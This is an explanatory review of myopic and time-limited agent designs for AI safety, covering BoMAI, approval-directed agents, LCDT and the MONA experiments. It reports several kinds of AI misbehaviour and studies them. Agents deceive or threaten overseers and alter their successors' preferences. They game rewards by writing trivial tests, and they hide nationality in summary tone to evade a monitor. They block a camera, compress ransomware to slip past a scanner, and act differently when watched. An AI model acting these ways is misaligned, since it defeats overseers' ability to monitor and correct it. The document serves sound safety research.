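An agent that expects to abandon its plan has two options, which Strotz called precommitment and consistent planning. Precommitment means binding its future self, as people do when they join a savings scheme that penalises early withdrawal. Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those its future self will follow.

Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's future selves as separate players in a game. In one example, the agent can take a reward that it values at 8 or leave the next decision to its future self. It would prefer a later sequence of rewards that it values at 9, but its future self weights rewards differently and will choose a sequence that the present agent values at only 5. So the present agent takes the 8. It would give up anything less than 1 unit of value to bind its future self to the sequence it prefers.

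People have few ways to change their later preferences, but an AI agent might be able to edit its own program or influence how developers train the next version. What it would change depends on its time limit. Looking ahead from today, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2 gives day 31 about 97% of the weight of day 30. When day 30 arrives, it will give day 31 only 83% of the weight of day 30. Constant discount factors of 97% and 83% would give effective horizons of about 36 and 6 days. Today's agent would therefore like its successor to be more patient. A developer who relied on the agent's impatience for protection could lose it if the agent made that change.

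An agent with a 14-day moving window would prefer its successors to stop moving the window, because it doesn't want them to sacrifice anything in the next 14 days for a reward on day 15. An agent that cares only about the present step is also inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's test, but it makes no plans for later steps and would give up nothing to control them.

Exponential discounting and a fixed end date give an agent a reason to preserve its successors' time preferences and no reason to change them. For example, if engineers set the discount factor γ too high and later try to lower it, the agent can expect its less patient successor to neglect rewards the agent values now.

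### Question-answering systems with an end date

*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a short online post, applies a fixed end date to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Nothing that happens after that date has any value to the system. The post distinguishes the time when the system thinks of a deception from the later time when it would benefit from it. If the end date falls between the two, the system gains nothing by carrying out the deception. It might even describe the scheme to its operators if it gets an immediate reward for a helpful answer.

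In the payment case, an oracle with an end date in 14 days would report the flaw. It could still deceive people for any gain that arrives before that date, so its designers have to know how quickly a deception could succeed. That time is likely to shrink as the oracle gets better at planning.

The system also needs a reliable clock. The post suggests using a physical process that is hard to alter, such as radioactive decay. If the system's goal referred to the reading on a clock instead of the actual date, it would have a motive to slow the clock and gain more time to earn reward. Operators who want to keep using the oracle must also set a new date when the old one passes. Even if the oracle expected this, it would have no reason to prepare for the next period, as long as it valued only rewards before the date currently set.

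### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines an end date with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps bring a reward of 0.

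BoMAI maximises only the reward of its current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside is useless to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call an agent unambitious if affecting the outside world in any particular way does not help it maximise current-episode reward. The argument holds even if the agent is capable and knows exactly how to take over the world.

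But the agent does have to believe that outside events cannot change its reward. An advanced agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory cell where the computer stores this episode's reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience is equally consistent with a model in which reward is what the operator enters and one in which reward is what the memory contains.

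Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less probable. They assume that a model which tracks the outside world during an episode needs more memory than one which tracks only the room. If they are right, then with a severe enough penalty the agent will almost certainly settle on a harmless model and keep it. On a public leaderboard of learning programs, the better programs used more memory in larger environments, which is some evidence for the assumption.

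The guarantee applies only in the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A more accurate model therefore supports the safety argument for BoMAI, whereas in an ordinary agent it mainly makes long plans more feasible.

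BoMAI would lie about the payment software to please the operator today, but not for a gain next month, because that gain belongs to a later episode. Its incentive is to give answers the operator finds convincing, and these may be wrong in ways the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this fault by trial and error. When an answer turns out to be wrong, a team of operators can ask the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its next proposal.

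The agent could also threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the agent can affect the world only through the operator. This defence is weaker if the system is useful only when the operator acts on the agent's advice. The algorithm is also impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of models.

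### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that chooses each action by estimating how highly its overseer would rate that action after considering it at length. The agent itself does not compare the long-term results of its actions, but the overseer can consider them, so the agent may carry out a plan that lasts for years if the overseer approves of every step.

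The drawback is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer. In chess, it would play moves the overseer thinks are good and pass over a better move that the overseer doesn't understand. Mistakes should do less harm than in an agent with the wrong goal. For example, an apathetic overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a half-hearted assistant rather than one that pursues a mistaken aim with full effort.

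The overseer's ratings must reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of giving way and believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and all others 0, the expected ratings are 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so the agent crosses. If a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.9 and a fatal crossing −100, the expected rating for crossing is −0.01, so the agent takes the detour.

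An approval-directed agent differs from one that maximises its next rating. Suppose flattery raises all of the overseer's later ratings by 0.2, but an overseer in any given state of mind rates honest work 0.1 higher than flattery. If honest work would get 0.6, flattery would get 0.7 once it had taken effect, so an agent that maximises its next rating flatters. An approval-directed agent compares how the overseer would rate both actions in the same state of mind, so it chooses honest work.

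This protection can fail if manipulation would reverse the overseer's preferences. Suppose the overseer rates honest work 1 and manipulation 0, but would give the opposite ratings after being manipulated. If an agent predicts future ratings and expects to manipulate with probability P, it expects a rating of P for manipulation and 1−P for honest work. It manipulates if P is above one half, so expecting to manipulate can lead it to do so. The overseer can avoid this by rating each action as if it had not taken place. Developers who use approval in training also face the problem of collecting good ratings.

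In the payment case, the agent reports the flaw if the overseer would, on reflection, disapprove of a false report. This depends on whether the overseer would understand what the agent was doing, and the month's delay makes no difference.

### Ignoring effects on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes limiting which effects an agent considers instead of how far ahead it looks. A limit on how far ahead the agent looks is hard to set. If it is too short, the agent is of little use, if it is too long, the agent may deceive people, and nobody knows how to find a safe value in between.

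Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action that causes the best results. An LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") does the same, but assumes that its action cannot influence any other agent's decisions or its own future ones. It therefore assigns those decisions the same probabilities whichever action it is considering.

The agent in the payment case would therefore report the flaw. It assumes that the overseer is equally likely to repair the software whatever the report says, so lying would lose it a point and gain it nothing. This works only because the scoring is automatic. If the overseer awarded the point, the agent would assume that its report didn't affect the reward, and it would be indifferent between telling the truth and lying. For the same reason, it would see no point in asking a person to open a door.

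In another test, the agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. If it misbehaves while watched, it earns 1 point and the run ends. If it cooperates there, it moves on to an unwatched step, where misbehaving earns 4 points and cooperating earns nothing. Always misbehaving earns 1 point, but misbehaving with probability 5/8 at each step earns 1.56 on average, so an ordinary planner has reason to cooperate some of the time. An LCDT agent always misbehaves, which lets developers catch it in training.

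LCDT does not limit long plans that involve no other agent. If the agent could hide the flaw by blocking an automatic update and later exploit it through an automatic payment, it would give that gain full weight whether it came in 30 days or 10 years. It could also start building a factory if it already expected its future self to continue the work. The rule also works only if the agent's model labels people as agents. An agent that modelled a person as a collection of physical parts could deceive that person as freely as it operates a machine.

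Critics raised further problems in the comments on the post. An agent could swap the wiring of two buttons, changing what your choice does, without believing that it had influenced which one you press. The proposal's defenders replied that the agent would at least not try to hide the change. Another critic imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite. It must assume that burning the kite won't affect the owner's decisions, so it expects the owner to keep flying a kite that no longer exists. It might also delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act as before.

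One defender accepted that an LCDT agent's picture of the world would be inconsistent while the agent was deciding. The defenders mainly want LCDT agents to predict what a person or group would decide, which doesn't require influencing anyone. LCDT might therefore suit a narrow kind of system, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that works with people.

### Objections to caring only about the present

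*Open Problems with Myopia* tests short-sighted agents with a button that gives 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. Not pressing it is the warning sign, because the agent gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent does. The paper describes several ways an agent that doesn't care about the next episode might still not press the button.

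An agent may expect its predecessors to reason as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 point but loses 10 from the earlier press, for a total of −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its total is 0. This reasoning, called superrationality, could let a series of one-episode agents carry out a long plan together. In the payment case, today's agent might lie to benefit its successor because it believes earlier agents did the same for it.

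Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step does better by not pressing it. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use might behave deceptively in training, because it could already be in the situation where deception benefits it.

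The agent might also suspect that it is a simulation. Suppose one button gives it 1 point and another takes 1 point from it but gives its predecessor 10. The agent may reason that the predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and give up the point to improve its chances of existing. The predecessor might not need a full simulation if it could work out by reasoning what the agent would choose.

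A possible reply is to build agents that don't reason in these ways. The post calls the missing theory "dumb decision theory". Agents that followed it would never cooperate with copies of themselves, keep bargains with agents at other times, doubt where they are or reward an earlier agent that simulates them. They would also never become or build agents that do these things. Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions, because it ignores what a choice reveals about earlier agents. It fails the last one, since an agent that follows it can gain by changing itself into one that makes such bargains. The gain would come mostly after the change, so this failure is more worrying in an agent with a long episode than in one that cares only about the present step.

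BoMAI plans with only the most probable model of the world, so uncertainty about where it is might not affect its plans. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* objected that this fails if the agent thinks it is *probably* in a simulation. Another commenter argued that common training methods already favour pressing the button, at least in agents that seek reward and have trained in similar situations. They still worried about agents that are unsure where they are and agents that change themselves.

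Other objections concern the agent's goal. An agent could care only about the present and have the goal of never pressing the button. Some short-sighted goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe. The post considers the most worrying goals, such as doing well in training for its own sake, more complicated than the goals developers intend, and doubts that training would lead to them. (Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted agent in the first place is a separate question.)

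An agent that wants immediate approval has a motive to get it by altering the overseer's mind. Developers can try to keep an action's effects from influencing the overseer's judgement, but the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it. Suppose the agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may approve of it because of the propaganda, but one who doesn't read it can't predict its effects. Rejecting every action the overseer is uncertain about would avoid this problem, but the agent could then take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

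## Training on immediate reward with an overseer's foresight

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a form of myopic training that credits each action with both its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. Nothing that happens afterwards changes that credit. The forecast plays the same role as the ratings in Christiano's approval-directed agents. Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tested it on language models and in a small simulated world.

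This training method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In a multi-step hack, the agent gets a high total reward through a strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might cover a security camera and later take what the camera was guarding. Multi-step hacks are harder for people to catch because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones or lead to a situation nobody has seen before.

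### One step of credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted return, so a reward at the end of an episode can strengthen an action at the start. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This is the same as adding the approval to the reward and then setting γ to 0. In practice, developers record whole episodes, cut them into episodes of one step each, add the approval to each reward and apply a standard training algorithm.

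In the payment case from the previous section, an agent could hide a flaw today and exploit it for 100 points in 30 days. Under MONA, those points never count towards today's report. Training encourages a false report only if it earns more reward and approval today than an accurate one.

A more general version looks m steps ahead and maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ₋₁ + rᴬ

where rᴬ is the overseer's forecast for everything after the last of these rewards. Setting m to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula resembles a short search with a terminal value, but the final estimate comes from the overseer and not from the agent's experience of results. It also imposes a hard cutoff after m steps.

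When m is above 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can still influence an action indirectly. If m is 2, training credits the first action with the rewards of steps one and two, but the agent's action at step two was also trained on the reward of step three. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be less harmful than ordinary training, though they find its effects hard to predict.

### Which later states are worth controlling

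An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the state the action directly produces, the immediate reward, and the approval. It has none over any later state or reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive over every state and reward until the end of the episode.

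To prove this, we draw an arrow from each quantity to the ones it affects. A control incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to something the agent's objective counts. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each of these states affects a reward that counts. Under MONA, the action still affects all those states, but the states after the first affect no reward that counts for this action.

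The overseer's approval counts toward the agent's reward, so the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action. The proof also assumes that the approval depends only on the action and its direct result. It covers only what the training objective rewards, so the trained model could still have long-range goals of its own.

Neither reward hacking nor total reward always increases with a longer planning horizon. Suppose an agent chooses once between two paths, the first with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the second with −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it takes the first path and ends with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it expects −9 from the first path and 9 from the second, so it takes the second and ends with −91. If it looks three steps ahead, it takes the first path again. Similarly, an agent can carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step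 happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents unlikely in the real world and much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

### Tests that are easy to pass

The first experiment models a situation where people need an agent's help to judge its work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. It then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but was not instructed to consider how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained the agent on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They told the agent it was a bad programmer so that it would start out weak enough for training to improve it.

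The test rating ran from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 0.1, so even a perfect rating was worth no more than passing one extra test. Suppose a thorough set of tests is rated 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, while an easy set is rated 0.7 and the program passes them all. Ignoring some small bonuses and penalties, the totals are 0.69 for the thorough set and 1.07 for the easy one, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests. MONA rewards test writing only by the weighted rating, which is 0.09 for the thorough set and 0.07 for the easy one, so it favours thorough tests.

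Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with identical rewards. Agents trained in the ordinary way earned more measured reward but wrote worse programs, as judged by high-quality tests not used in training. After about 500 training steps, one such agent was given the problem of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called the standard sorting function. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but MONA did not reinforce them.

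The ordinary agents received the same ratings for their tests, so the experiment also shows that feedback on every step isn't enough to prevent this hack. Some developers give such feedback, often called process supervision, but still train the agent to maximise its total reward over all steps.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that easy tests are also correct. If the rating depended only on correctness, they would earn as much as thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage them. Lindner agreed that the outcome would then depend on what the model tended to do before training. He thought the rating model had also given more thorough tests higher ratings, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness, and he expected human overseers to have a similar rough sense that repeating one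 test is odd. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step, even if the overseer can't see what the dishonest one is for.

### Loan summaries with a hidden signal

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided, from its summary alone, whether to accept it. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but they invented the data so that nationality was the best clue. They marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. They then made every applicant whose final answer was "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore gives the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality gives it 100% of the time.

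A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that relies on cash flow is right 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that knows the nationality can average 1. A second language model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored well above that, although both kinds had average penalties below 0.002. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the right answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

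The ordinary agents had been passing on nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary warned of "very little disposable income".

To test whether this required coordination between the two steps, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well with them as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way any reader would respond to a gloomy summary. Later the agent did much better than the copy, so it had learned to read signals that the copy missed.

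In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training, so the monitor's penalty probably did not teach it to hide the information.

MONA scored well partly because the task was simple. The agent received no reward for including useful facts in its summary, but Lindner told Filan that the applications were short enough for it to repeat nearly everything relevant. He said he would expect worse decisions with long applications and a limit on the summary. In that case, an overseer could approve summaries that seem to contain what a decision needs.

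Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding, such as signalling through their opening bids, but always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The game therefore couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### A middle range of horizons in the gridworld

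The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the optimisation horizon directly. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. However, the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box earns 1 point, as much as the agent would lose over 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. An agent with a full horizon therefore always scores more by blocking the camera, provided it has time to push in both boxes.

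To produce the approval, the researchers first computed the best policy for a corrected reward that penalises pushing in a second box. They used the future reward this policy would earn as the overseer's forecast. Because the policy would never push in a second box, blocking the camera would not increase its reward, so the forecast gives the agent no extra credit for blocking it. To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random noise to the forecasts.

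They computed the agent's policy exactly for every optimisation horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With noise-free approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps, and eventually in every case.

When the overseer's approval was noisy, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to push in any box, because it depended almost entirely on the overseer's unreliable forecasts. With a medium horizon it did the task as intended, and with a long one it hacked the reward. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps worked well. More noise narrowed the range of horizons that worked by raising its lower end, since the agent had to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. The upper end hardly moved, because it depends on how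 many steps separate blocking the camera from the second box.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a middle horizon worked best, but in their case the cause was the planners' inaccurate models. The gridworld agent has an exact model and plans perfectly. A long horizon does harm there because the reward is wrong, so better planning would not raise the upper limit on the horizon.

In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the longest horizon that avoided hacking rose with the number needed. A real developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to make a cautious guess.

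The researchers also tested an agent without approval. It needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked the reward less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits how MONA works, with the short horizon providing most of the safety and the approval providing most of the competence.

The contrast clearly held for neural networks trained with the PPO algorithm, according to the released results that Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

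| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries the hack. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a network that always hacked. MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch.

Random noise is a mild kind of error, as Lindner acknowledged to Filan. The first steps of a harmful plan are usually hard to find by chance, so an overseer who errs at random will rarely encourage such a plan consistently. A systematic bias that favoured those steps would be worse, but the experiment didn't include one.

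### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test whether an overseer could make better forecasts by trying out what follows an action. After the agent wrote a summary, an unchanging copy of the model used it to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the training still looked only one step ahead, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone.

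MONA's training algorithm doesn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions. Here, however, the immediate approval for a summary already included the result of a second step, the copy's decisions. A neutral summary could earn no more than 0.4 on average from those decisions, but one that swayed the copy against English applicants could earn more. The agent could therefore earn the higher reward without planning for its own next step.

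The researchers describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What training can encourage |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Only steps the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
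| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Also hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and scores the result | Also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the actual reward | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

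They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It allows more than the first because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out.

The prediction market shows how more accurate foresight can make training less safe. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary. Filan argued more generally that the danger arises when an overseer foresees a good result without understanding how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the step that prepares for it, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. But an overseer with partial understanding might approve an agent's proposal to set up a company, rightly expecting a profit but not knowing that the company will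 cheat its customers. Lindner considered such partial understanding less likely than either extreme, but agreed that keeping outcomes from influencing the overseer's approval is a central difficulty with no general solution yet.

### How large a step can be

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could, in a single step, write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This sometimes happened, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty on long programs. Giving a flattering answer also takes a single step, so preventing flattery requires other methods, such as better tools for the people who rate the answers.

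Developers have some choice over what counts as one step. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings, so it can be a single web request or a whole turn of conversation. Lindner gave Filan the example of a research agent whose developers might stop it after an hour to ask whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the final result.

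Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies that the overseer can still evaluate, but also more room to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than people can judge accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptable in a single step. Lindner includes setting up a plan from which people couldn't recover among the unacceptable actions. The more an agent can do in one step, the shorter the steps must be. Farquhar and colleagues write that this could be a severe restriction for agents with strongly superhuman abilities, though nobody knows how severe.

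### Moves that a person would not foresee

An agent trained with MONA can surpass its overseer. Suppose the overseer forecasts, for each action, how much reward they would earn if they took over afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and forecast earns at least as much measured reward as the overseer would. If the overseer's own policy is already the best possible, the agent's is too.

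In the bus engine example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the overseer would never replace an engine. Under that policy, a worn engine is worth 2.00 and a low-mileage one 3.45. Keeping a worn engine scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.00 = 2.00, and replacing it scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45 = 2.61. The overseer's accurate forecasts are therefore enough to make the agent replace worn engines, which is the best policy.

The method fails on strategies that need several unfamiliar steps in a row. If a first step pays off only when a second follows, and the overseer wouldn't take or foresee the second, the first gets no credit in the forecast. That is why blocking the camera earned no approval in the gridworld. The same limitation would also rule out some brilliant strategies. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in the second game at first looked like a blunder to experts.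 Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, and might never do so.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic about this example. Lee took the move seriously immediately, and commentators soon found sense in it. Some other computer innovations looked bad until people looked about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Filan proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval signal and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and also expected that MONA could produce a research assistant much better than he was, because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of.

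A developer who doesn't trust the measured reward has less to lose from such restrictions. In the programming task, the agents with lower measured reward wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers of early 2025 systems monitor them more closely and correct hacks as people found them. They thought MONA would become necessary when people could no longer detect or correct important hacks, and perhaps earlier for developers who cannot accept even rare hidden failures.

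They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. In their example, an agent tasked with earning money learns to email ransomware, and a scanner catches it. If its developers train it further with a penalty for being caught by the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code first so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval. This protection works only if compressing and sending are separate steps, because an agent that does both in one step can still gain by avoiding the penalty.

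The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes ignore instructions against reward hacking while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. This weakens the case for relying on instructions, but MONA would help only with hacks spread over several steps.

### Safety plans and follow-up research

Google DeepMind's plans include MONA, though as research. An April 2025 post on the company's approach to safety describes MONA as a way to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to people (Google DeepMind, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's longer plan, relies mainly on training a model to have the right goals and limiting the damage if that fails. It lists "safer design patterns" among the techniques that can strengthen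 these defences. Shah and colleagues also caution that training against a monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour.

Some common training practice already resembles MONA. Lindner told Filan that companies usually optimise one response at a time when they train chatbots on human ratings. But when developers train agents to carry out long tasks, they can reward the final result of many actions.

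The overseer in the gridworld had forecasts from a policy that already solved the task, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced that overseer with two simple statistical models trained on examples of behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of the hack. The difference between the two probabilities served as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

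This result is weak evidence about whether MONA can work with a learned overseer. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has few chances to hack. Heath points out that longer training might lead either to competence or to renewed hacking, and that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

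The largest gap is the lack of realistic tests. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had started with much more complex programming tasks, but the language models available then explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to improve them. He expected such experiments to be far easier with newer models, and hoped that someone would choose a useful task, try to build the best possible agent for it, and compare ways of producing the approval on that task.

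## Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted agent

Safety proposals that rely on myopic training often assume that it will produce a myopic agent, one whose own goals are short-sighted.

If training credits an action only with reward from the same episode, benefits in later episodes never reinforce that action. An agent that gives up reward in the current episode for reward in a later one scores worse in the current one, so training makes that behaviour rarer. After enough training, the agent acts as if later episodes did not matter. Developers then conclude that later episodes really don't matter to the agent, and that it will act the same way in situations it never met in training.

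The last step is hard to justify because very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. In the payment case, suppose developers train the agent in one-day episodes and give it 1 point for each accurate report. An agent that wants today's point reports the flaw. An agent that wants customers' payments to be safe for years also reports it, as does one that hopes to exploit a flaw next year and expects developers to retrain it if they catch it lying now. All three earn the same reward every day, so the reward doesn't favour any of these goals over the others.

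### Far-sighted behaviour at γ = 0

The earlier steps can fail too. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test in which an agent trained at γ = 0 can earn more in the long run by giving up immediate reward. At each time step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
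|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points and raises the next one by 1 point. An agent with a discount factor γ above 0.5 therefore gains by cooperating, while one with γ = 0 should always defect. The designers want to see defection here, because an agent that cooperates is investing in the future.

The agent's whole policy was one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it at γ = 0 with a simple standard algorithm, it learned to defect, as expected. They then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained at γ = 0 with the same rewards,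 but in large populations they often came to cooperate.

A learner that cooperates with probability p earns (p − 1)/2 per step on average. That is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates nine times in ten and −0.45 for one that cooperates one time in ten, so the outer loop tends to copy the more cooperative learners. Meanwhile, each learner's own training pushes it back towards defection. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

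Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so the longer interval it usually uses cannot be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the outer loop scores it. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, led to cooperation without any outer loop. In three of five runs at γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Most of its defections had followed defections and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves had followed cooperation and earned 0, so its estimates credited each move with the effect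 of the previous one.

As a remedy, the researchers moved every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another learner. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training. However, ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news service. There, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. A recommender could therefore predict clicks better either by learning readers' tastes or by changing the readers. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more change than ordinarily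 trained ones only when they were right more than 60% of the time. A weak learner may therefore look harmless under a training method that brings out far-sighted behaviour in a stronger one.

An agent that consists of one number cannot have goals about the future. It cooperated either because the outer loop kept copying cooperators or because its reward estimates were biased. The experiments show that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they cannot show what goals a large neural network would develop.

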